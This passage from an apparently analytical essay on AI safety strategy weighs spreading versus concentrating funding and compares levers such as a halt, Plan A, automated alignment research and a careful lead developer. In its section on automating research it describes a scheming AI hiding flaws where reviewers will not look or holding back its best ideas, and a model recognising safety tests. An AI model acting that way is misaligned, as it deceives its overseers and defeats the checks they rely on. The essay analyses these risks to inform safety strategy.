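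Their analysis is a useful start, but it is no substitute for experiments. A cross means only that a technique might fail, so counting crosses treats likely and unlikely problems alike. The text and the table are also inconsistent in places. For example, according to the text, iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but the table has no cross for either. Adding them would raise its total from two to four. The table also relies on the assumption that representation engineering will keep working on far more capable systems. If researchers can no longer find the right patterns in such systems, debate and representation engineering will share a second weakness.

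Developers can't easily combine some of the techniques. Scientist AI would need a new kind of training from the start, so a company couldn't just add it to an existing model, though it might use a Scientist AI to guard another AI. Dung and Mai also left out monitoring, testing and laws, where funders may find safeguards with different weaknesses.

### The three-layer model

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), consider how to divide a budget among defences. In their model, a threat must get past three layers to cause extinction. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience lets some people survive and rebuild. The chance of extinction is:

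p = c × g × e

Here *c* is the chance that the threat gets past prevention, *g* the chance that it then gets past response, and *e* the chance that it then gets past resilience. If these are 20, 50 and 10 per cent, the chance of extinction is 1 per cent.

Halving any of the three halves *p*, because each one multiplies the others. More generally, if a funder cuts *c* by a fraction *r*, the result is:

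(1 − r)c × g × e = (1 − r)p

The result is the same if the funder cuts *g* or *e* by that fraction instead. But equal cuts in percentage points don't have equal value. Taking five points off *c* reduces the risk of extinction from 1 to 0.75 per cent, compared with 0.9 per cent for *g* and 0.5 per cent for *e*. The cut to *e* does the most good because it halves the chance of getting past that layer.

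The best layer to strengthen is the one where a funder can most cheaply halve the chance of a disaster getting past it, which is not always the weakest layer. If a layer is weak because nobody has worked on it, the first halving may be cheap. But it may be weak because little can be done. Once a large asteroid has hit the Earth, for instance, people can do almost nothing to keep the damage from becoming global. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend spending on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies instead.

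The right choice also depends on the size of the budget. Suppose that halving the chance of getting past prevention costs $5 million the first time, $10 million the second and $40 million the third, and that the first halving at each of the other two layers costs $20 million. A funder with $15 million should spend it all on prevention, which cuts the risk to a quarter. A funder with $55 million could cut the risk to an eighth by spending it all on prevention, or to a sixteenth by paying for two halvings at prevention and one at each of the other layers. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues likewise conclude that spreading tends to be best only when the total budget is fairly large.

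The model covers only extinction. Prevention also averts catastrophes that most people would survive, so anyone who cares about those should put more effort into it. Resilience may do little against a hostile AI, which could search for survivors and anticipate their plans. The model also leaves out the effects of one layer on another. For example, travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow research on a treatment.

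Some events weaken defences without being the main threat. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. Planes had been diverted to that airport after a terrorist attack at another one, and the congestion kept taxiing planes off their usual separate route. Similarly, a regional war could make it harder for governments to cooperate against many other dangers.

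As with the steps in a theory of change, multiplying averages can mislead. If half of all misaligned AI systems have a 10 per cent chance of getting past each of three layers and the other half have a 90 per cent chance, the average for each layer is 50 per cent. Multiplying those averages suggests that 12.5 per cent of the systems will get past all three layers. The real figure is 36.5 per cent, because the stronger half usually get past every layer.

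### Why partial measures might fail together

Soares of MIRI thinks AI systems may become much more capable across many fields at once, while their good behaviour fails to carry over. He calls this the "sharp left turn". Evolution selected humans for having descendants, but people invented birth control once they became intelligent enough. Similarly, an AI could stop pursuing the aims its developers trained into it once it had new abilities and options.

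If Soares is right, a single event would defeat many safeguards. Some researchers want to train AI to be truthful, so that people can ask it whether it is plotting against them. Soares asks what would keep it truthful after that event. Others want to train a second system to report what the first one knows, but he expects the second system to stop understanding the first just when its reports matter most. He thinks that if AI were divided into narrow services, they would either be too weak to matter or include one powerful enough to raise the same problem. An agreement between AI companies would allow more time, but someone would still have to find a solution. He presented some of these plans through imaginary conversations and warned that he had probably misunderstood them in important ways.

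In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares says a big reason for his pessimism is that almost nobody works on the most central technical challenges. He compares the field to pandemic planners who ignore the worst diseases and encourage people to eat more healthily. He doesn't think alignment is extraordinarily difficult, but he predicted "death by problem not assailed" because of this neglect.

Soares wants researchers to concentrate on one problem but try many solutions to it. He says he would start to think the odds were favourable if 200 people were pursuing about a hundred largely unrelated approaches to the central problem, even if he doubted each one. A hundred independent approaches, each with a 2 per cent chance of success, would have an 87 per cent chance of producing at least one success, compared with 10 per cent for five approaches. He and Millidge disagree mainly about which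 problem the various approaches should address.

The main disagreement is over whether AI will improve suddenly enough to make today's safety methods useless. Barak expects future systems to be largely scaled-up versions of current ones, so he doubts that methods which show no promise now will work later. Karnofsky finds a rapid leap plausible but has seen no reason to think it more likely than not. Chan observes that improvised safety methods have kept working on more capable models, which supports their view. But Soares didn't expect much more warning before such a leap, so this evidence hardly counts against his theory, and the theory is hard to test before it is too late.

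### Minimum scale and divided attention

A funder can also spread money so thinly that nothing gets finished. Suppose five safeguards each cost $20 million to build and a funder has $40 million. If it gives each one $8 million, it will have five unfinished safeguards and no protection. If it finishes two that each fail independently 10 per cent of the time, both will fail only 1 per cent of the time.

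Projects also need a minimum amount of attention. If each project needs three full-time researchers, a group of nine can run three projects, but if it starts nine, it will probably finish none. Every additional project also needs someone to manage it and someone to check the results. Experienced people are already in short supply in AI safety, so a funder that doubles its number of projects may halve the supervision each one gets.

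### Karnofsky's playbook and Todd's list

Karnofsky distinguishes a plan from a playbook. A plan makes sense when people will almost certainly fail by default and have to achieve several goals to succeed. A playbook is a set of actions that can each improve the odds, so people can try several and do more of whatever works. Karnofsky thinks that AI safety needs a playbook, because there is a real chance of avoiding disaster even without much more effort. He chose four interventions that would each help even if people badly neglected the others:

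| Intervention | What modest success could do | What great success could do |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Make training accurate enough to align the first roughly human-level AI | Produce a cheap method that also works on far more capable systems |
| Standards and monitoring | Encourage companies to take more care, even if the rules are easy to evade | Lead to laws that the US and other governments enforce internationally |
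| A successful, careful AI company | Fund safety work and set an example for other companies | Gain a lead of several months and use it for safety research |
| Information security | Make powerful AI harder and slower to steal | Add little more, except perhaps a way to contain misaligned AI |

Karnofsky considers the third intervention the riskiest, because an AI company can do enormous harm and outsiders can't be sure that its leaders will behave well. He also has a connection to Anthropic through his marriage. Anthropic's record supports both sides of his argument about standards, since the company dropped its pledge to pause but built working safeguards.

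Todd chose his priorities differently. He looked for work that people with many different views would consider helpful or at least harmless, then for the most neglected work with the greatest potential benefit, especially in the most dangerous scenarios. His 11 priorities are:

1. Speed up research on aligning and controlling AI.
2. Test what AI can do and track computing power, so that no company can secretly use AI to speed up its own AI research.
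3. Agree on red lines and plan emergency responses, including an off-switch.
4. Prepare for an international slowdown.
5. Stop any person, company or country from gaining unchecked power, and work towards a treaty to share AI's benefits.
6. Make it harder to steal the most advanced models.
7. Prevent the worst engineered pandemics, for example by monitoring wastewater and stockpiling protective equipment.
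8. Prepare for later questions, such as how to treat digital minds and govern space.
9. Prepare to use AI for all of this work.
10. Make more people aware of the risks and train them to help.
11. Improve the list.

Todd's list and Karnofsky's playbook both include alignment research, testing and security. Todd's list also covers pandemics and concentration of power, which Karnofsky's playbook leaves out because it deals only with misaligned AI. Todd's list doesn't include building a careful AI company, which many people concerned about AI consider harmful.

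Karnofsky's method guards against other people neglecting their part, while Todd's guards against mistaken beliefs about AI. But Todd's method can mean passing up a choice with higher expected value. Suppose there are three views of AI. A safe choice does 3 units of good whichever view is right, while a contested one does 10 units of good if the first is right but 2 units of harm if either of the others is. If the three views are equally likely, the safe choice is better, with an expected 3 units of good compared with 2. If the first view has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the contested choice is better, with an expected 5.2 units.

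Agreement can also mislead. Todd looked for points of agreement among the people in the field he most respects, but they may read the same arguments and make the same mistakes. A minority view such as MIRI's could be right and still have little influence on his list. Todd accepts that every intervention on the list could easily make things worse, and he thinks anyone who feels sure they are helping is wrong.

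### One person and the whole field

The field can spread its effort without each person doing so. Suppose the best division of 1,000 researchers is 500 in alignment, 300 in monitoring and 200 in security, but the current numbers are 700, 200 and 100. A newcomer who would be equally good at all three should work full-time on monitoring or security. If everyone instead divided their week in the ideal proportions, the totals would look right, but few people would become experts in anything.

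A small donor with $5,000 can give it all to the best project they know of, because other donors are funding the rest. Coefficient Giving can't do the same, because its choices largely determine how the whole field divides its effort.

Karnofsky recommends personal fit as a reasonable way for most people to choose among his interventions, which would also spread people across them. But choosing by fit won't fill every gap. For example, if few people have the skills to enforce AI regulations, hardly anyone choosing by fit will pick that work.

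Some people want the field to agree on a central plan. They point out that even a perfect method for controlling AI would protect nobody unless every important developer used it, and that an international agreement would be incomplete without a way to enforce it. A public plan would show which steps are missing and where people are duplicating work. Even a bad plan could be useful, because critics could find its flaws and suggest a better one.

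The main danger of a central plan is that one mistake could misdirect everybody. WHO's malaria campaign suffered from this, while its intensified smallpox programme left countries room to adapt. AI safety organisations could similarly choose their own strategies while publishing a shared map of who, if anyone, is working on each step. This would give them much of the benefit of a central plan with less risk that they all fail together.

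### When each policy wins

| | Concentrate if | Spread if |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | It can complete only one useful project | The next dollar would do more good on a second project |
| Evidence | One option is clearly much better | The leading options are too close to separate |
| Causes of failure | One cause would defeat all the safeguards, and you can work on that cause | The safeguards would fail for different reasons |
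| Who is deciding | One researcher or small donor | A large funder or the field as a whole |

These conditions can conflict. Suppose a large funder has $50 million and can spend it on ordinary safeguards or on the problem that worries Soares. If AI improves gradually, the safeguards would cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points and work on his problem would cut it by 2. If AI makes a sudden leap, the safeguards would achieve nothing and work on his problem would cut the risk by 4 points. A funder that has to choose one should choose Soares's problem only if it thinks the chance of a leap is above two-thirds.

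Suppose that the first $25 million spent on either option achieves 80 per cent of what $50 million would. If the chance of a leap is 50 per cent, spending everything on safeguards cuts the risk by 5 points on average, spending it all on Soares's problem cuts it by 3, and splitting the money equally cuts it by 6.4. An equal split does better than funding only one option as long as the chance of a leap is between about 11 and 90 per cent, so people who disagree strongly about the future of AI could still agree on how to divide the money. But if work on Soares's problem achieves nothing until it has the full $50 million, splitting the money is no longer worthwhile, and the funder has to decide which side is right.

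## Is there a decisive lever in AI safety now?

People who think one lever could decide how AI turns out usually name slowing AI development, getting AI systems to do alignment research, or putting a careful developer in the lead. All three respond to the worry that AI may become dangerous before anyone knows how to make it safe. A slowdown would give researchers more time, AI systems could get more research done in the time available, and a careful developer could use its lead to work on safety.

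### MIRI's case for a halt

MIRI's *The Problem* argues for the longest slowdown. It first claims that AI won't stop improving at human level. In the game of Go, computers took about a year to go from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. MIRI expects AI to reach *superintelligence*, meaning that it far surpasses people at everything, including science and war. Such an AI would pursue its aims persistently, because long, difficult tasks require it. Today's training rewards good behaviour, but developers can't tell what aims lie behind it. They can't find out by testing either, because watching someone play a board game doesn't show you whether they would abuse real power.

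MIRI concludes that nobody should build superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, which could take several generations of researchers. Its research leaders put the chance of human extinction at 90 per cent or more if governments don't act forcefully and soon. Other experts' estimates vary widely. MIRI quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as suggesting 10 per cent over 20 years on one occasion and more than 50 per cent on another.

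The case for a long delay doesn't depend on MIRI's figure. Suppose the risk is only 10 per cent and a ten-year delay would halve it, a cut of 5 percentage points. By the earlier calculation, which counted only people alive today, a delay has to cut the risk by almost 0.4 points a year to be worthwhile, or nearly 4 points over ten years, so 5 would be enough. The weaker of these two assumptions is that researchers would use the ten years well enough to halve the risk.

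MIRI first wants governments to build an "off switch", which is a more modest request than a halt. Governments would find out who is developing advanced AI, track the developers' chips, confine the work to a few monitored sites and agree on who can order a shutdown. They could also use the switch in a smaller emergency, such as AI systems clogging the internet. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by MIRI's technical governance team, acknowledges that a halt would be difficult to achieve and is not a complete strategy, because somebody still has to work out how to build AI safely.

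### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, became famous in 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race to superintelligence ends in disaster. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which recommends what governments should do instead but does not predict that they will do it. In the group's scenario, the plan delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, and *A Short Summary of AI 2040* describe the main steps. (Scott Alexander is a blogger who wrote parts of the plan.)

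1. The US and China stop training new models and declare where their chips are.
2. They move nearly all the chips to data centres that both countries can inspect, and control where new chips go.
3. In the early 2030s they let companies train more capable models, up to a limit that both countries raise together. Companies must share their research but not their models' weights.
4. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI that is about as capable as the most brilliant people. They keep it in guarded data centres and use it to work on alignment.
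5. Around 2040, if they are confident that they have solved alignment, they give AI a veto over the most dangerous decisions, such as launching nuclear weapons, and go on to superintelligence.

The plan doesn't include a permanent halt, on the grounds that it would fail. Treaties rarely last. Alexander points out that two successive US-Russia nuclear arms treaties held for a few decades, while the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years. A longer halt also gives a cheating country more time to build dangerous AI in secret. As chips and training methods improve, a university might one day train a model that now requires a data centre the size of a city.

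Whether a long halt is better than a short one depends heavily on how likely the deal is to last. Suppose a deal has a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year, and that a collapse before researchers finish means failure. The deal has a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten years but only an 8 per cent chance of lasting fifty. A fifty-year halt is the better choice only if researchers would be nearly eight times as likely to solve alignment in fifty years as in ten. If the yearly chance of collapse is 1 per cent, they need to be only one and a half times as likely.

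Plan A accepts this reasoning and says people should prefer a halt if they expect the deal to be stable and doubt that more capable AI would help with safety. Soares doubts that it would help. He told Mowshowitz (2026, *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*) that people using AI systems to work on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. But he called the plan the best concrete vision of a good future he had seen, and thought that attempting it might produce evidence that convinced world leaders to halt.

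That comment appeared in Mowshowitz's collection of reactions, alongside a warning from the researcher Tom Davidson about "dry tinder". Plan A adds data centres while holding AI's abilities down, so if the deal collapsed, both countries could use the extra chips to race faster than they could have without a deal. To guard against this, Plan A would put each country's new data centres where its rival could seize them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. China would then destroy its own chips rather than let the Americans take them. One critic couldn't imagine Canadian voters agreeing to thousands of Chinese data centres. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, says adding data centres is a good idea only if secret projects are a serious threat and both inspection and chip destruction are reliable.

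### Could anyone catch a cheat?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports growing agreement among AI developers that they may soon need to slow down, but that none can afford to do so alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, a well-known puzzle in game theory, two sides each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. Suppose a company or country values the four possible outcomes like this:

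| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You slow down | 3 | 0 |
| You race | 4 | 1 |

Racing gains you one more point than slowing down, whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 point each, although each would have got 3 if both had slowed down.

An agreement can change this if cheats expect to lose more than the one point they gain. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the penalty must exceed 2 points. If they catch a tenth, it must exceed 10. So weak inspections require severe penalties, which governments may be reluctant to carry out.

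MIRI would dispute the table's payoff of 4 for winning the race. It thinks superintelligence would kill whoever built it, so winning would be worthless. If both sides agreed and valued winning at less than 3, the payoff for both slowing down, each would slow down as long as it trusted the other to do the same. Persuading governments that the danger is real could therefore do as much for an agreement as better inspections.

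Inspectors would mainly track computing power. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls it one of the most promising things to verify, because developers can't build frontier AI without it. Governments could control where chips go, or modify the chips to help enforce the rules. Harack's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds workable ways to verify several kinds of agreement, but expects political resistance to detailed checks on mobile devices that use AI, especially weapons. A treaty about large data centres would probably be easier to enforce than one about military drones.

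Some of the equipment doesn't exist yet. Alexander says the monitoring technology for Plan A would take one or two years to get ready. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* calls for research on converting data centres so that they can run existing models but can't train new ones. Work on parts of this has started. It also calls for research on how to inspect an AI system without exposing its owner's secrets. If governments agreed to a slowdown tomorrow, they would have to begin with cruder checks.

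The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips through sales records and the power use of large data centres. It thinks a country using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to build an AI that gave it a decisive advantage. That estimate depends heavily on how quickly training methods improve. Suppose that training such an AI today would take every chip a country has. The hidden chips would be enough after about six years if better methods halved the computing power required every year, or about twelve years if they halved it every two years.

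One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought the plan's main weakness was that somebody might discover a method so efficient that superintelligence could run on modest hardware, and Plan A would make companies publish their research. The reader wanted governments to restrict the spread of new AI research, as the US has done with military radar since the Second World War. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, replied that the public needs access to the research to judge whether AI is safe. Another commenter pointed out that if only the American and Chinese governments knew of such a method, each could use it in secret. Tracking chips would be of little use whether the method was published or secret, so a slowdown based on chips works only while dangerous AI needs a lot of them.

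### What have governments been willing to do?

Support for preparing a slowdown grew quickly in 2026. In late July, employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The programmer Simon Willison counts 1,324 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They urge the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they aren't asking anyone to slow down now. Their request is therefore close to MIRI's off switch, although many of them work for companies that MIRI wants to stop. By contrast, a 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a ban on superintelligence. It had more than 50,000 signatories, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter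 65*.

In September Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), he proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between governments. Anthropic promised to take the first step on its own, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Neither company can take the other two steps alone, and those are closer to an actual slowdown.

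As of late September, President Trump's White House had refused to slow AI down, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord, unenforceable in court, on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. Four days earlier the US had announced a dialogue with China about superintelligence and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Governments could use such a channel to begin negotiating about chips, but neither country had promised to limit anything.

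However, the US government has already held back particular models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had to suspend two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged that it had similar abilities. A government that intervenes in releases may be willing to do more after a serious accident. But delaying a release doesn't stop a company from training the next model, so these cases are weak evidence about whether the US would accept limits on training.

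Plan A predicts that the leading AI companies will strongly oppose it, because sharing research would remove much of their advantage. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that it is still good to recommend the right policy "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen". Alexander adds that governments tend to adopt whatever plan is available when a crisis comes. This is a good reason to prepare a plan, but a crisis could just as easily produce a worse policy, such as a faster race.

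Many critics object that superintelligence isn't near, so there is nothing to slow down. Some compare the warnings to old predictions that AI would soon replace radiologists. The journalist Timothy B. Lee objects instead that superintelligence wouldn't bring anything close to unlimited power. Mowshowitz thinks both objections are wrong but agrees that anyone who believes them should oppose Plan A. Alexander also accepts that he is wrong about everything if AI is on course to produce only a few impressive innovations in the 2040s.

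These objections count much more against a slowdown now than against preparing for one. If the sceptics are right, Plan A would restrict companies and delay useful technology for nothing, whereas building tools to track chips would waste relatively little money. A slowdown does well on most of the seven tests as long as dangerous AI needs many chips, but so far there is little sign that governments would adopt one.

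### Getting AI to do alignment research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith argues that safety researchers need help because they are few and work slowly. If AI speeds up the rest of AI development while safety research continues at a human pace, safety will fall behind. He therefore wants researchers to aim first for AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts.

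Carlsmith thinks building a safe AI research assistant is a better target than making superintelligence safe directly. Anyone who could build a safe superintelligence could also build a safe but weaker assistant, so the assistant can't be harder to build. People might also manage to build the assistant even if they couldn't make superintelligence safe themselves. He expects that an AI capable of taking control from people could also do safety research, so somebody will probably have a capable enough system at some point. The difficulty is getting it to do the research honestly and well.

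OpenAI tried this approach in July 2023, when it started a team called Superalignment to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Even if OpenAI had kept that promise in full, the team's share would have shrunk as the company's total computing power grew. If a company doubles its computing power every year, a fifth of the original amount is 2.5 per cent of the total three years later.

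OpenAI closed the team after ten months, following a wave of resignations. Jan Leike, one of its leaders, said the company had given the team far too few resources. Like the early raids on Schweinfurt, this attempt was too short to show whether the target was right. But it shows that a company can announce a large safety programme and abandon it within a year.

AI's technical ability is no longer the most obvious obstacle. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, says that AI models went in four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. It is harder to know whether their research is right. Carlsmith divides research into three kinds:

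| Kind of research | How people check it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Improving a score | See whether the number goes up | Making a model faster |
| Ordinary science | Experiments and mathematical proof | Testing whether a monitor catches sabotage |
| Conceptual research | Mostly by thinking and arguing about it | Deciding whether a safety plan would still work on superintelligence |

Capabilities research has a lot of the first kind, while alignment research has a lot of the second and some of the third. Carlsmith thinks people can check the second kind fairly well. He would automate the experimental work first and use the results to improve the methods for checking everything else. For example, AI systems could run thousands of experiments on how to detect lying, and people could use the best detectors on an AI that is giving advice about strategy.

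More research doesn't help much if people can't tell good work from bad. Suppose AI systems propose 1,000 ways to align superintelligence, of which 10 would work. If reviewers accept 90 per cent of the good proposals and 5 per cent of the bad ones, they will accept 9 good proposals and about 50 bad ones. Only about 15 per cent of the accepted proposals would work, and that share stays the same if the AI systems produce ten times as many proposals of the same quality. If reviewers accepted only 0.5 per cent of the bad proposals, about 64 per cent of the accepted proposals would work.

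MIRI doubts that people could build a team of reviewers this good. In its view, too few people can recognise a fatal flaw in an alignment proposal, and whoever was in charge would have to pick them out from many others with strong incentives to exaggerate. The team might also have to reject every proposal for years, which would be difficult in a company waiting to launch a product. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argued that capabilities researchers can measure success in revenue and try again when they fail, while alignment researchers have to rely on human judgement and may get only one attempt. If so, AI will speed up capabilities research more than alignment research.

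The problem is worse if an AI is *scheming*, which means secretly working to gain power. It could put flaws where reviewers are least likely to look, or hold back its best ideas without anyone knowing. Carlsmith sees three ways to deal with this. Scheming might not arise in the systems people use, researchers might detect and prevent it, or they might get useful work from a scheming AI by checking everything it produces. He considers the last option quite scary. Researchers already have trouble with detection, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise the tests meant to reveal bad behaviour.

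Barak objects that there may never be a suitable time to hand over the work. The plan assumes that AI will be able to do expert research before people widely use dangerous AI. But in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* he expects AI to improve unevenly, with some abilities reaching expert level years before others. Companies will use it in important jobs as soon as it is useful. By the time AI is better than human safety researchers, people will depend on it for much else, and they may recognise only afterwards that they have passed this point, as happens with recessions.

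He also thinks an automated researcher would be hard to isolate, because it would need to browse the web and use other people's data and software, and attackers could use any of these to manipulate it. He wants companies always to devote a fixed and sufficiently large share of their computing power to safety research and monitoring, rather than wait for AI to reach expert level and then use it for safety first. The amount would grow with the company, unlike the amount OpenAI promised to Superalignment.

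Barak's argument counts against a plan to stop and solve everything at one point, but he supports using AI for safety research as models improve. Carlsmith doesn't think people would have to hand over the whole job to AI. They could keep checking the research and step in when something looked wrong. The approach could still backfire if companies used it as an excuse to develop AI faster, claiming that AI would solve the remaining problems.

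### Putting a careful developer in the lead

Supporters of this lever usually think nobody will stop AI development. If some company is going to build powerful AI first, they want it to be one that takes the danger seriously, and they usually suggest Anthropic. Such a company could use its lead for safety research, as in Karnofsky's playbook. It would also have the most advanced systems to study, and governments would be more likely to listen to it.

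This lever works only if the leader's choices affect the outcome. MIRI thinks they don't, because it expects any superintelligence built with today's methods to kill everyone, whoever builds it. If alignment is only moderately difficult, a few months of careful work could change the outcome, so the leader's character matters much more.

The leader also needs a long enough lead. In the AI Futures Project's default forecast, only two months separate AI that outperforms the best human experts from superintelligence. A company three months ahead of its rivals would have to notice what it had built, stop immediately and solve the remaining problems before the others caught up. When two companies' best models are about equally good, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's were in 2026, neither has much of a lead to use this way.

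A company's intentions can change too. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, and OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team. Outsiders mostly rely on what a company publishes about itself, so they might not notice a change until it is too late. Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside the company, which would help if they were free to publish what they found.

Backing a careful company may also speed up the race. Suppose donations and talented staff raise its chance of leading at the crucial moment from 20 to 30 per cent, and its leadership would cut the risk of catastrophe by 8 percentage points. The support then reduces the risk by 0.8 points on average. If the extra competition pushes every company to hurry and raises the risk by 1 point, the support does more harm than good. Nobody knows the real figures, but supporters have to estimate both how much their help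 changes the company's chance of leading and how much good its leadership would do.

Chan says Anthropic already employs most of the field's talent, so if the company is wrong about an important question, most of the field could be wrong with it. People who work there, own its shares or hope to join may also be slower to criticise it. But some research is very difficult without access to the most advanced models, so safety researchers who stayed outside the leading companies might achieve less. A funder who likes Anthropic can reduce the risk that its mistakes go unchallenged by paying for critics who don't depend on it, since Anthropic can raise money elsewhere.

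Some people want a country to take the lead instead. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* examines a national project in which the US government races to build advanced AI and then controls its development worldwide. The project would have to meet seven challenges:

- stay ahead of other countries
- keep advanced AI from terrorists
- avoid a war
- overcome any technical limits
- avoid building misaligned AI
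- turn its lead into a decisive advantage
- prevent an authoritarian takeover

If each challenge had an independent 80 per cent chance of success, the project would succeed only 21 per cent of the time. The challenges are not independent, so the true figure could be higher. But they also conflict, because trying to gain a decisive advantage over China makes war more likely. MIRI's team rates the risks of loss of control, war and authoritarian rule from such a project as high, and only the risk of misuse as low. MIRI already favours a halt, so these ratings are better evidence of its reasoning than of the size of each risk.

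### How the three levers depend on one another

Carlsmith compares AI development to exploring a dark cave where some surfaces are covered in a slime that releases poison gas when touched. The explorers need a lamp to melt the slime (safety research), a torch to see where it is (ways of measuring danger), and the patience to stand still until they have cleared the way (slowing down when necessary). A pause alone is not enough, because the explorers still need a way to clear the slime or some other way out of the cave.

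A simple calculation shows how much each lever depends on the others. Suppose AI systems work ten times as fast as human researchers, but people still have to do part of the work themselves, mostly checking. Amdahl's law, introduced earlier, gives the amount of research completed before dangerous AI arrives, measured in years of work at today's pace:

| Who does the research | Half a year available | Five years available |
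|---|---|---|
| People only | 0.5 | 5 |
| AI, with people doing a fifth of the work | 1.8 | 17.9 |
| AI, with people doing a twentieth | 3.4 | 34.5 |

If solving alignment takes one year of work at today's pace, AIs doing the research are enough without a slowdown. If it takes four years, a five-year slowdown is enough without AI researchers. If it takes 15 years, people need both, and if it takes 30, they also need better ways of checking research that leave less work for human reviewers. If it takes 100 years, even all three are not enough. The table counts all research as correct, so it overstates the progress made by work that nobody can check.

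A careful developer could supply the half-year by stopping while it was ahead and putting its AI systems to work on safety. To get five years, it would almost certainly need an agreement with its rivals or laws that applied to all of them. Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion. He doubts that governments will agree to a long pause, and thinks automated research matters most when people can get only a short one. But he says restraint remains extremely important, because even an excellent automated researcher needs time to do the work.

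The levers can also interfere with each other. Plan A would require every company to share its research, so a careful developer would lose most of its lead. Anthropic's investors and the people who have spent years helping it get ahead would have to accept this. Plan A also argues that China would be more willing to sign while it is behind, because a deal would stop the gap from growing. An American lead could therefore help bring about a slowdown, if the US were willing to give some of it up. Export controls on chips may help in the same way, though they could also make China less likely to trust an American offer.

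One reviewer of Plan A, in *A Short Summary of AI 2040*, noticed that it includes too little about why anyone would pay for enough safety research during the slowdown. Companies that can't profit from better algorithms may cut their research budgets. Chan found the same gap in the 2024 plan, which also covered how to gain time more fully than how to use it. A government negotiating a slowdown could address this by requiring companies to devote a fixed share of their computing power to safety, as Barak suggests.

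### What would change people's minds?

Which of these levers people choose depends mostly on how soon they think AI will become dangerous, how hard they think alignment is, and how much they expect governments to do. Someone who thinks that superintelligence is close, alignment is very hard and governments can act will favour a halt. If they think alignment is only moderately hard, Plan A becomes more attractive, because capable AI could help during the slowdown. If they don't expect governments to act at all, they are left with automated research and a careful developer, however hard they think alignment is. Someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away has little reason to choose any of the three now.

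These beliefs are hard to test, but each side could say in advance what would count against it:

| View | What should make its supporters doubt it |
|---|---|
| A long halt is necessary | Researchers develop a theory that correctly predicts how AI will behave in new situations as it becomes more capable |
| Plan A is the best option | Inspectors find many more hidden chips than expected, or AI gets out of a well-guarded data centre |
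| AI can do most alignment research | Reviewers often miss flaws that other researchers have deliberately planted in AI-written work |
| A careful developer should lead | The company releases a model despite failing its own safety checks, or rivals repeatedly catch up within weeks |
| Superintelligence isn't near | AI completes research projects lasting months, including laboratory work, with almost no human help |

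The first row is the most difficult because good results on today's models hardly count against MIRI's view, as with Soares's sharp left turn. MIRI could help by predicting intermediate results, such as how often AI systems will sabotage safety research once they can do most of it unaided.

Researchers could run the test in the third row now by hiding 100 known flaws in a set of AI-written safety papers and counting how many the reviewers find. If the reviewers found only 60, nobody should rely on that process to approve a plan for superintelligence. A good result would be weaker evidence, since a scheming AI could choose flaws that no human had thought to plant.

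Opinions about governments should change most easily, because governments act in public. If the US and China used their new dialogue to exchange even a rough count of their largest data centres, sceptics of a slowdown would have reason to reconsider. If both governments saw an obvious warning, such as AI seriously damaging a hospital network or power grid, and still refused to discuss limits, supporters of Plan A should put more effort into measures that work without a treaty.
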